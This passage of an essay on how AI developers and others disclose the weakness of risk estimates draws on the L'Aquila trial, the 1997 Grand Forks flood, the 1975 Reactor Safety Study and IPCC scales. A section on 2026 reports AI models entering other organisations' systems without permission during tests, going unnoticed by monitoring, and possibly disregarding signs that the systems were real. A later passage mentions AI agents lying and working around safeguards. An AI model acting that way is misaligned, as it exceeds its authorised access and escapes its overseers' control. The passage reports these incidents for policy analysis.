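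The committee's duty was also unclear. In May 2012, during the trial, Italy rewrote the law that defined it, and Scotti thinks the new wording probably wouldn't have supported a conviction.

On 10 November 2014, three appeal judges cleared the six scientists. They cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended, which would not leave him with a criminal record (Mackinnon, 2014). A year later the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed the six acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from the national geophysics institute, INGV. It also upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, an official whose own comments had been part of the case (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). By then, the scientists had spent years defending themselves.

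### Grand Forks: a forecast without its margin of error

The US National Weather Service gave plenty of warning before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997, and still got much of the blame. In late February it issued an "outlook", a long-range estimate that the river would rise to 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with average rain and snow. Grand Forks and its neighbour East Grand Forks prepared for 49 feet, but the river reached 54.35. Most of the 60,000 residents had to leave. The *Executive Summary* of the service's review puts the damage there at $3.6 billion and attributes no deaths directly to the flood.

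The National Weather Service had enough past outlooks to show how wrong this one might be. Its *Forecasting Methodology* lists 11 earlier years for East Grand Forks, in which the average-weather outlook missed the actual peak by a mean of 3.2 feet. Twice it was about 9 feet too high, and in 1989 it was 4.3 feet too low. The service could have published that record next to its 49-foot outlook. Adding the worst previous underestimate would have given 53.3 feet, still a foot below the actual peak. Higher levees might have failed too, but more people would have had a reason to buy flood insurance or move their belongings.

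Much of the error arose because the river exceeded anything the forecasters had measured. Their model used past floods to convert the volume of water into a height. It extrapolated above the old record without displaying an explicit warning.

The National Academies found that none of the forecasts included a numerical measure of uncertainty, but some mentioned it in general terms. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, many people still developed "a false sense of precision". The service had repeated the figure of 49 feet for weeks, only 0.2 feet above the record flood of 1979, which the city had survived.

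People also misunderstood the two numbers. The policy researcher Roger Pielke, quoted in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, found in interviews that some officials took 47.5 to 49 feet as the full range of possibilities, while others took 49 as a maximum. The 49-foot figure was closer to a median, so the river had about an even chance of exceeding it. Between 14 and 18 April the service raised its forecast from 50 feet to 54 in small steps. Each time, people tried to add a little more to the levees, until it was too late to save the higher neighbourhoods or critical buildings.

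*National Weather Service to blame for error in flood crest?* (Benson, 1997) quotes Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks, on the service's forecast: "They not only missed it, they blew it big." He told flood victims that they weren't at fault for lacking insurance, because they had trusted the forecast. Ten years later, in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), he said residents would have been better prepared if the forecast had been more precise or had stressed its uncertainty. The service replied that it had never presented the forecast as perfect. Mike Lukes, one of its hydrologists, thought people's anger "depends on who got wet or not", which is a good description of outcome bias.

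At L'Aquila, the public message was more certain than the science. At Grand Forks, the forecasters stated their doubts too vaguely for people to use, and doing so did little to protect them from blame. The service now stresses uncertainty more strongly and gives a range of worst cases, but it didn't find a format that suited everyone. When its reviewers asked people what they wanted, some preferred a single number, and some wanted a range but said they would use only the highest value.

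### Hood on avoiding blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood explains in *The Blame Game* (2011) how the prospect of blame shapes what officials and organisations do. On his account, people blame somebody only when they think a harm could have been avoided and hold that person or organisation responsible for it. People notice losses more than gains of the same size, so an official may care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit.

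Hood describes three ways of avoiding blame. Presentational strategies are attempts to change what people believe, for example with excuses, justifications or a distracting announcement. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, often by delegating a decision to a contractor or an expert committee. Policy strategies are choices of rules and routines that leave an organisation less exposed to blame, such as following a standard checklist or no longer giving advice.

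An AI company uses a presentational strategy when it adds the same general warning to every document, and a policy strategy when it stops publishing risk estimates so that nobody can call them wrong. Responsibility can also move for good reasons. Pielke recommended that local officials, not the weather service, decide how much flood risk a town accepts. This is sensible because local officials know what losses the town can bear, but it would also have shifted the blame to them.

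Hood thinks that avoiding blame can do some good. It can make people more careful, and arguments about fault can establish who was responsible for what. Fear of blame could therefore encourage a company either to disclose an estimate's weaknesses or to hide them.

### A simple model of the incentive

The following model is only illustrative. Let p be the chance of failure that the company itself believes in. Let Bn be the blame it will face after a failure if it did not disclose the weakness of its estimate, and Bd the blame if it did. Let c be the cost of disclosing now, in bad headlines, lost sales or awkward questions. A company that cares only about these costs will disclose if

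p(Bn − Bd) > c

Suppose c is 1, Bn is 100 and Bd is 60. A company that believes the risk is 1% expects disclosure to save it 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 units of blame. That is less than c, so it stays silent. If it believed the risk was 5%, it would expect to save 2 units and would disclose. The break-even risk is 2.5%.

The companies that most trust a low estimate therefore have the least reason to disclose its weakness. This is unfortunate, because their listeners most need to know when that trust is misplaced. The BSE case fits this pattern, since officials who felt that the disease would never infect people had little to gain from adding that they might be wrong.

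A company can partly correct for this by allowing for the chance that its own method is poor. In the example at the beginning of this section, the risk was 1% if the method was sound but 2.9% once observers allowed for that chance. With a break-even point of 2.5%, a company that made the same allowance would disclose, but it would keep quiet if it took its 1% at face value.

The difference between Bn and Bd may be small, because outcome bias suggests that people will blame a company after a disaster even if it stated the odds honestly. Bd could even be larger than Bn if a court treated the company's warning as proof that it had foreseen the harm, which was the central issue in the Fukushima trials. In that case, the company would never disclose. But in the vaccine experiments, people lost less trust in a speaker who had admitted doubt before the bad news came, and a similar effect here would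 lower Bd.

In the model, a company has no incentive to disclose when the possible harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to blame it. A catastrophe that bankrupted the company would have a similar effect, since beyond some point further blame would do it no more harm. Self-interest is therefore least likely to produce disclosure where the possible harm is greatest. A legal penalty for misleading statements can raise Bn, and a rule that every developer must disclose can lower c, because no company would stand out for admitting its doubts.

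### What happened after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they led outsiders to ask what the companies had believed about their models beforehand.

OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. A week later it added that its models had compromised accounts on further services, and on 26 August it published a technical report. Journalists and safety groups soon focused on its earlier risk classification. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as a "High" cybersecurity risk, the lower of the two levels in its safety policy. Several experts told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that the models involved seemed to have reached the higher level, "Critical". At that level, the policy requires OpenAI to halt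 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the classification but promised a report after a review with outside advisers. Tyler Johnson, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the policy put the models at "Critical", but pointed out that its wording was vague enough to dispute. If experts can't agree whether a model has crossed a threshold even after an incident, the public can't have learned much from the classification beforehand.

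In an earlier dispute, in February, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its policy required for a model rated "High". The company replied that the safeguards weren't necessary because the model had not shown that it could work independently for long periods. The models in the July incident reportedly did so for days. Johnson treated this as a vindication, but they were different models, so the July incident doesn't prove that OpenAI's judgement in February was wrong. Fischhoff's experiments are also a reason to be careful about judging the February decision by what happened in July.

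Members of Congress wanted more than the companies' own accounts. On 31 July, the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing and express concern that the company had apparently failed to notice the activity in real time (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar sent questions to both companies, and on 2 September he called their answers insufficient.

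Casar (2026) asked OpenAI how and when it had classified the models, who had made the decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began. Casar was right to ask, because a dated record lets people judge a decision by what the company knew at the time. Without one, they can judge it by little more than the outcome. A developer that expects to be judged in hindsight has a good reason to write down its estimate, and its doubts, in advance.

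In a separate letter, Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone had warned it of such an incident, and what it still didn't know about each one. Anthropic said the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. If someone had warned the company and it told nobody, it would be more to blame for its silence.

Some of the demands made candour harder. Casar asked both companies whether they would commit to guardrails that "guarantee no recurrence". No developer can honestly promise this, and one that did would be repeating the mistake made at L'Aquila. The letter to OpenAI also criticised its reliance on outside investigators who had said they couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Casar was entitled to want the original logs, but the letter used the investigators' honesty about their limits as an argument against accepting their work.

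Anthropic published a longer account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), two days before Casar's letter. The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its monitoring had not adequately covered tests run by outside firms. It also listed questions it hadn't fully answered, including whether its models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. It identified two kinds of bad behaviour, motivated reasoning and recklessness, both of which had appeared in its earlier reports on its models.

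There is little sign that these earlier warnings reduced the blame. Casar's letters to the two companies use the same sentence to accuse each of not taking the incidents seriously enough. But the letters are a poor test of the model, because they mainly concern what the companies disclosed after the incidents, and the incidents differed in size.

The companies became more open about some of their doubts after the incidents. Anthropic, for example, changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low". The model predicts this because a failure raises p, but a simpler explanation, that the companies had learned something, predicts it too. Anthropic's admission in February that one of its judgements was uncomfortably subjective fits the model less well, because the company still rated the risk "very low". Perhaps the admission was unlikely to hurt the company because few people would see it, or perhaps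 the company thought it owed readers the truth.

The model also leaves out the benefits of disclosure to everyone else. Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. Casar then asked Anthropic to commit to a technical report of "comparable depth" to OpenAI's. OpenAI bore the burden of its announcement and report, while Anthropic learned about a failure it had missed and the public learned about incidents at two companies instead of one. A company that considers only its own burden and blame will ignore such benefits and disclose too little.

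## What an adequate disclosure says, and how it differs from a disclaimer

On 18 January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Congress that it no longer considered its best-known estimate of reactor accident risk reliable. The commissioners had to decide what to withdraw, what to keep and whom to tell. An AI developer whose risk rating is in doubt faces the same decisions.

### As unlikely as a meteor

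The estimate came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. No reactor of the type then in use had ever had a core melt, so the team estimated the probability from smaller failures. They started with an event such as a burst pipe, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators along each path. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

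The public mostly saw the 12-page executive summary, which gave the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people as one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor. The comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A separate table showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor could also cause 170 extra cancers a year, possibly a few thousand over the following decades. The uncertainty in the probabilities, a factor of five in either direction, was even easier to miss because it was given in notes under the graphs.

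*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces this summary to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A 1957 study for the agency had estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people, and officials hoped that Rasmussen's results would "bury" it. One commissioner, James Ramey, saw the new study's value for public relations and added the comparison with everyday risks. Rasmussen had warned at the start that there would be "a significant lack of precision in our final result".

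Congressman Morris Udall complained that supporters of nuclear power were using the study to help pass a law limiting companies' liability for accidents. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method Rasmussen's team had used to estimate the probability of a core melt, and recommended that the NRC use it more. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. Rasmussen's team hadn't allowed for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which pushed the estimate up. But the team had also dealt badly with common causes, such as fires and earthquakes, that can disable several safety systems at once, and this could have pushed the estimate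 down.

A risk estimate can be far too low if it ignores a common cause of several failures. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that one fire causes all three failures, the total is about 101 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the fire.

There was also too little operating experience to check Rasmussen's estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that much operation without a core melt shows only that a reactor's annual probability of one is probably below 1 in 100, which is 200 times his estimate.

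Lewis and colleagues also found the full study, which was nearly a foot thick, "inscrutable". They kept having to go from the main volume to one appendix after another, often without finding out how the team had done a calculation. The executive summary was easy to read, but they objected to its "soothing" tone and thought it didn't emphasise the uncertainty enough.

### What the commission took back

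As NRC chairman, Hendrie (1979) sent Congress a statement in which the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said they did not regard the estimate of the overall risk as reliable. They kept the method and still allowed their staff to use it to compare reactor designs or types of accident. They didn't offer a new figure for the overall risk because the reviewers had given them no basis for one.

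The NRC also tried to reach people who had relied on the old estimate. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, the commission's secretary, Chilk (1979), told staff to send the review and the new statement to every known recipient of the study, in the United States and abroad. From then on, they could send out the study only with both documents attached. They also had to look for past licensing decisions that had relied on its estimates, so that the commissioners could judge whether the reliance was justified. An AI company that changes a rating from "very low" to "low" could likewise send the new rating to the officials and customers who received the earlier one, and list the releases that depended on it.

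Five days later, *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, showed how differently people could interpret the correction. Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether it meant that nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, which he expected most viewers to wonder. Lewis said no, but "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, was confident that the same methods would eventually show nuclear power to be safer than other sources of energy. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought that the review had demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. He wanted some of them shut down, though he admitted that nobody could prove they were unsafe either.

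The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had some trouble explaining its position. The Illinois Commission on Atomic Energy (1979) complained that the NRC's press release was much harsher than the review and unfair to Rasmussen's team. The NRC replied that the two were consistent if read carefully. In reply to another letter, it said that it had not withdrawn its support for the study but had accepted Lewis's review. This was defensible, since the NRC had kept the method, but few people who had seen the news would have guessed it.

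On 28 March, ten weeks after the correction, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had what the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the priorities of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't adequately reflect this finding. But the correction discouraged NRC staff from using the study at all. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, quotes a former official who recalled the correction's "chilling effect on the staff".

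The partial core melt at Three Mile Island is also evidence about the 1-in-20,000 estimate. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then (a round figure), the estimate implied a 2% chance of a core melt. At five times the estimated rate, the limit given under the graphs, the chance would have been nearly 10%. The accident therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued instead that the study's results as a whole were most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

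### Six questions

Lewis and colleagues recommended that where the data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what nobody can quantify. Someone who has to rely on an estimate needs answers to six questions about those limits. The NRC could have answered all of them in 1978, mostly from the review:

| Question | Possible answer about reactors |
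| --- | --- |
| What does the estimate rest on? | Failure rates for individual parts, and expert opinion where data were missing |
| How have similar estimates fared? | Earlier attempts gave wildly different results, and nobody could check them |
| Who disagrees, and by how much? | One reviewer doubts that the method can show the risk to be far below the limit set by experience |
| What would change it? | Evidence that a single fire or earthquake could disable several safety systems |
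| Who checked it? | Seven reviewers, who could not follow many of the calculations |
| Which way is it more likely to be wrong? | Unknown, because there are errors in both directions |

The size of a disagreement matters because experts disagree about almost everything. Wellock describes a dispute around 1970 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. General Electric put the probability at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so even their lowest estimate was 40 billion times the company's figure. Anyone told only that General Electric's figure was "disputed" would not have known that the gap was so large.

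People also need to know what would change an estimate, so that they can recognise relevant news. Most people couldn't do this when a cat caught BSE. An AI company could name the test result or incident that would make it raise its risk rating.

The direction of error will often be unknown, but that is still worth disclosing. Taylor and Kendall each thought the uncertainty favoured the view they already held. Saying plainly that the error could go either way won't stop partisans from thinking this, but it may help everyone else.

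### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how much to trust the finding. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. The IPCC's scientists choose a level based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

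In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used both its likelihood and confidence scales to describe sea level rise. It judged that, with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that it couldn't rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets might collapse, and it labelled this higher figure "low confidence". A city can use this information to build a sea wall for a 1-metre rise and leave room to make the wall higher later.

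An AI company could likewise call a risk "very unlikely (low confidence)". That would be much better than "very low", because the likelihood would have a numerical meaning and the label would show that the basis was weak. But some people would misread "low confidence" to mean that the company didn't expect a catastrophe. The label also wouldn't show why confidence was low. And the IPCC generally gives a likelihood only when it has high confidence in the finding, so under its usual practice most estimates of AI catastrophe would get no likelihood.

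Lohn's simpler proposal is that policymakers who ask about an AI risk should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If both answers are "weak", the estimated probability is mostly guesswork.

Lohn also shows how to adjust an estimate for the reliability of its source. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The accusation gives 80% support for his guilt, and the other 20% belongs under "don't know" rather than innocence, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence either way.

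The same method can be applied to two estimates of AI risk. A company estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe and a researcher estimates 10%, and an analyst considers each of them 30% reliable (all three figures are invented). The analyst multiplies each estimate by 0.3 and puts the remaining 0.7 under "don't know":

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 0.003 | 0.297 | 0.70 |
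| Researcher | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The analyst mostly learns how little anyone knows from both the company's estimate and the researcher's, even though the two seemed to disagree strongly. The plausibility of a catastrophe, which is 100% minus the evidence against one, is about 70% under the company's estimate and 73% under the researcher's.

This is a good exercise for analysts, but I wouldn't put the results in a press release. The 30% is itself a judgement, and most readers would take a headline calling catastrophe "70% plausible" to mean it was 70% likely. Lohn's two questions are more useful to the public than the arithmetic.

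### Letting other people judge the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should not only describe how sure they are but also publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Those scientists would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on the investigators' judgement calls.

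Cotra expects publishing the evidence to help in several ways. Competing companies could learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could join in, and their incentives differ because a catastrophe would harm them but they have less to gain from fast progress. It would also be easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

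There are limits to how much anyone can publish. Cotra acknowledges that when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it described its methods but didn't release the prompts it used. Rasmussen's team published a huge amount, but expert reviewers still struggled to follow it.

Most voters will never read test logs, however well organised, so they need a short disclosure. Specialists need the evidence behind it. Publishing both works best, because a company is less likely to publish a misleading summary if hundreds of scientists can check it against the evidence.

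### A "very low" rating, rewritten

Suppose a company rates a risk as "very low" after a small survey of its staff, the kind of evidence that METR criticised in its review of Anthropic's February report. The following disclosure is an invented illustration of about 120 words:

> We rate the risk that this model will speed up AI research enough to cause a catastrophe as very low, meaning under 1% in the next year. We base this rating mainly on a survey of 20 staff, who all doubted that the model could replace a junior researcher. A sample that small can miss a view held by one in seven people. We have never checked whether such surveys predict what a model can do. One of our two outside reviewers thought the evidence too weak for this rating. Because our staff want to release the model, the rating is more likely to be too low than too high. We will withdraw it if the model finishes a month-long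 research project without help.

The company could have written "This assessment is subject to significant uncertainty." That would be true, but it would give a regulator nothing to act on. After reading the longer version, a regulator could ask for a bigger survey or a direct test of the model's research skills, speak to the reviewer who disagreed, and watch for the event after which the rating would no longer hold.

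The disclosure states the rating's main weakness in its second sentence, immediately after the rating. A journalist who quotes only the opening will probably include it, and a journalist with room for only one line can write "'very low', judging mainly by a survey of 20 staff". The experiments on trust suggest that people will trust the rating less after reading about this weakness, as they should.

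Writing the disclosure may also lead the company to change the rating. Nothing in the survey supports the figure of 1%, and whoever has to write about both together will probably notice. The company may need to say instead, "We don't have enough evidence to rate this risk", and explain what it will do until it has more.

### Doubt as a product

Companies can also use honest-sounding uncertainty to avoid action. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. The evidence was already strong and got stronger over the next decade, but the companies kept emphasising unanswered questions. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

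Historians call the tobacco companies' strategy manufactured doubt. Many of the companies' statements were accurate, since scientists didn't know exactly how smoke caused cancer. But people could see that smoking was killing people without knowing how. The companies demanded much stronger proof that cigarettes were dangerous than they ever offered that cigarettes were safe.

An AI company could, without lying, publish a "low" risk rating when it wants to release a model, then tell legislators who propose a law that nobody can estimate catastrophic risk. The second statement may be true, but then it applies to the rating too.

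### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even a sincere disclosure can have bad effects on the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. People guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in some cases the person guessing knew this.

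People didn't discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. To illustrate with invented amounts, suppose the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the other person, a little wary, guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28 and the other person, now twice as wary, guesses $24, so the warning has made the guess less accurate.

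*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers exaggerate after giving a warning. They may do so strategically, to make up for how much they expect people to discount the advice. They may also feel that the warning makes it fair to exaggerate, which is known as "moral licensing".

Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how serious the problem is. Cain and Banker (2020) write in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They are sceptical, because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

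These studies concern conflicts of interest rather than weak evidence, but moral licensing could affect disclosures of both. A researcher who begins with "this is only a guess" might feel free to say 30% instead of 10%, and a company might feel free to say "very low" instead of "low". Disclosing the weakness is still better than staying silent, since people would rely on the estimate anyway and would know less about it. But the risk of licensing is a reason for a company to write down its evidence before it chooses a rating, and to have someone who gains nothing from the release check whether the evidence supports the rating. Publishing an independent rating next to the company's own would also help, because most people can't work out how much to discount a biased one.

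### Doubt as a reason to dismiss, and as a reason for caution

People on both sides of the AI debate cite the weakness of the estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates should be left out of policy because they are so weak. They add that a government owes people an especially good explanation when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls more on some groups than others.

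In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is more sympathetic to governments relying on established science than most people who worry about extinction are. Cotra thinks that governments that relied on it less would probably ban vaccines rather than regulate AI thoughtfully. But establishing science takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, 94 years before the IPCC's first report. Cotra fears that waiting for similar proof about AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

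Evidence about AI can also go out of date before anyone can repeat the study. Cotra describes a randomised trial by METR in which the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from later that year, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. A disclosure should therefore give the date of its main evidence.

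In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price offers the principle that the more disastrous a potential failure is, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it". He applies this to the debate about AI and complains that even well-qualified commentators overlook it.

A simple calculation shows how demanding the principle is. Suppose a town can reasonably ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill ten people. The expected number of deaths is 0.001. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people on Earth, the probability that gives the same expected number is

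0.001 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 8 trillion

Ignoring the risk from AI would require a very reliable estimate that it is tiny, and nobody can estimate it anywhere near that precisely. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a poor reason for ignoring the risk. A company's statement that the risk is "very low" isn't enough either. The NRC's staff instructions made a related point about reactors, warning that it was hard to have much confidence in estimates far below what experience had shown.

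The principle should apply only to scenarios there is some reason to take seriously, because anyone can invent one in which everybody dies, and nobody can show that every such scenario has a probability below 1 in 8 trillion. For AI, Cotra points to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task. These examples show that some of the behaviour a catastrophe would involve is real, though not that a catastrophe is likely.

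Price's principle also doesn't settle what to do about a risk we shouldn't ignore. It could support better tests, a delayed release or a long pause in development, and the effects of those measures are uncertain too. Someone who argues for a pause because the risk is unknown should also admit how little anyone knows about what the pause would do.

### A test

One way to tell a disclosure from a disclaimer is to ask whether the statement would be just as true of a much better estimate. If it would, it is a disclaimer.

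The 1975 reactor study opens with a notice that nobody involved "makes any warranty, express or implied", or accepts liability for its accuracy. Lewis and colleagues' review of the study has the same notice. This disclaimer would fit good calculations as well as bad ones, but the reviewers' finding that Rasmussen's team had dealt badly with common-cause failures would be false of a study that had dealt with them well.

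An adequate disclosure is specific to the estimate it describes. "Highly uncertain" is too general, because people can say it about almost any forecast. "We surveyed 20 staff and have never checked whether such surveys work" is more informative, because a company that had surveyed 2,000 people and compared the results of earlier surveys with what its models later did couldn't truthfully say it.

Manufactured doubt can pass a test of specificity, as the tobacco companies' doubts often did. It therefore also helps to check whether the speaker admits the same weakness when that is inconvenient. A company that opposes a law because nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe should state that limitation next to its own "low" rating of the risk.
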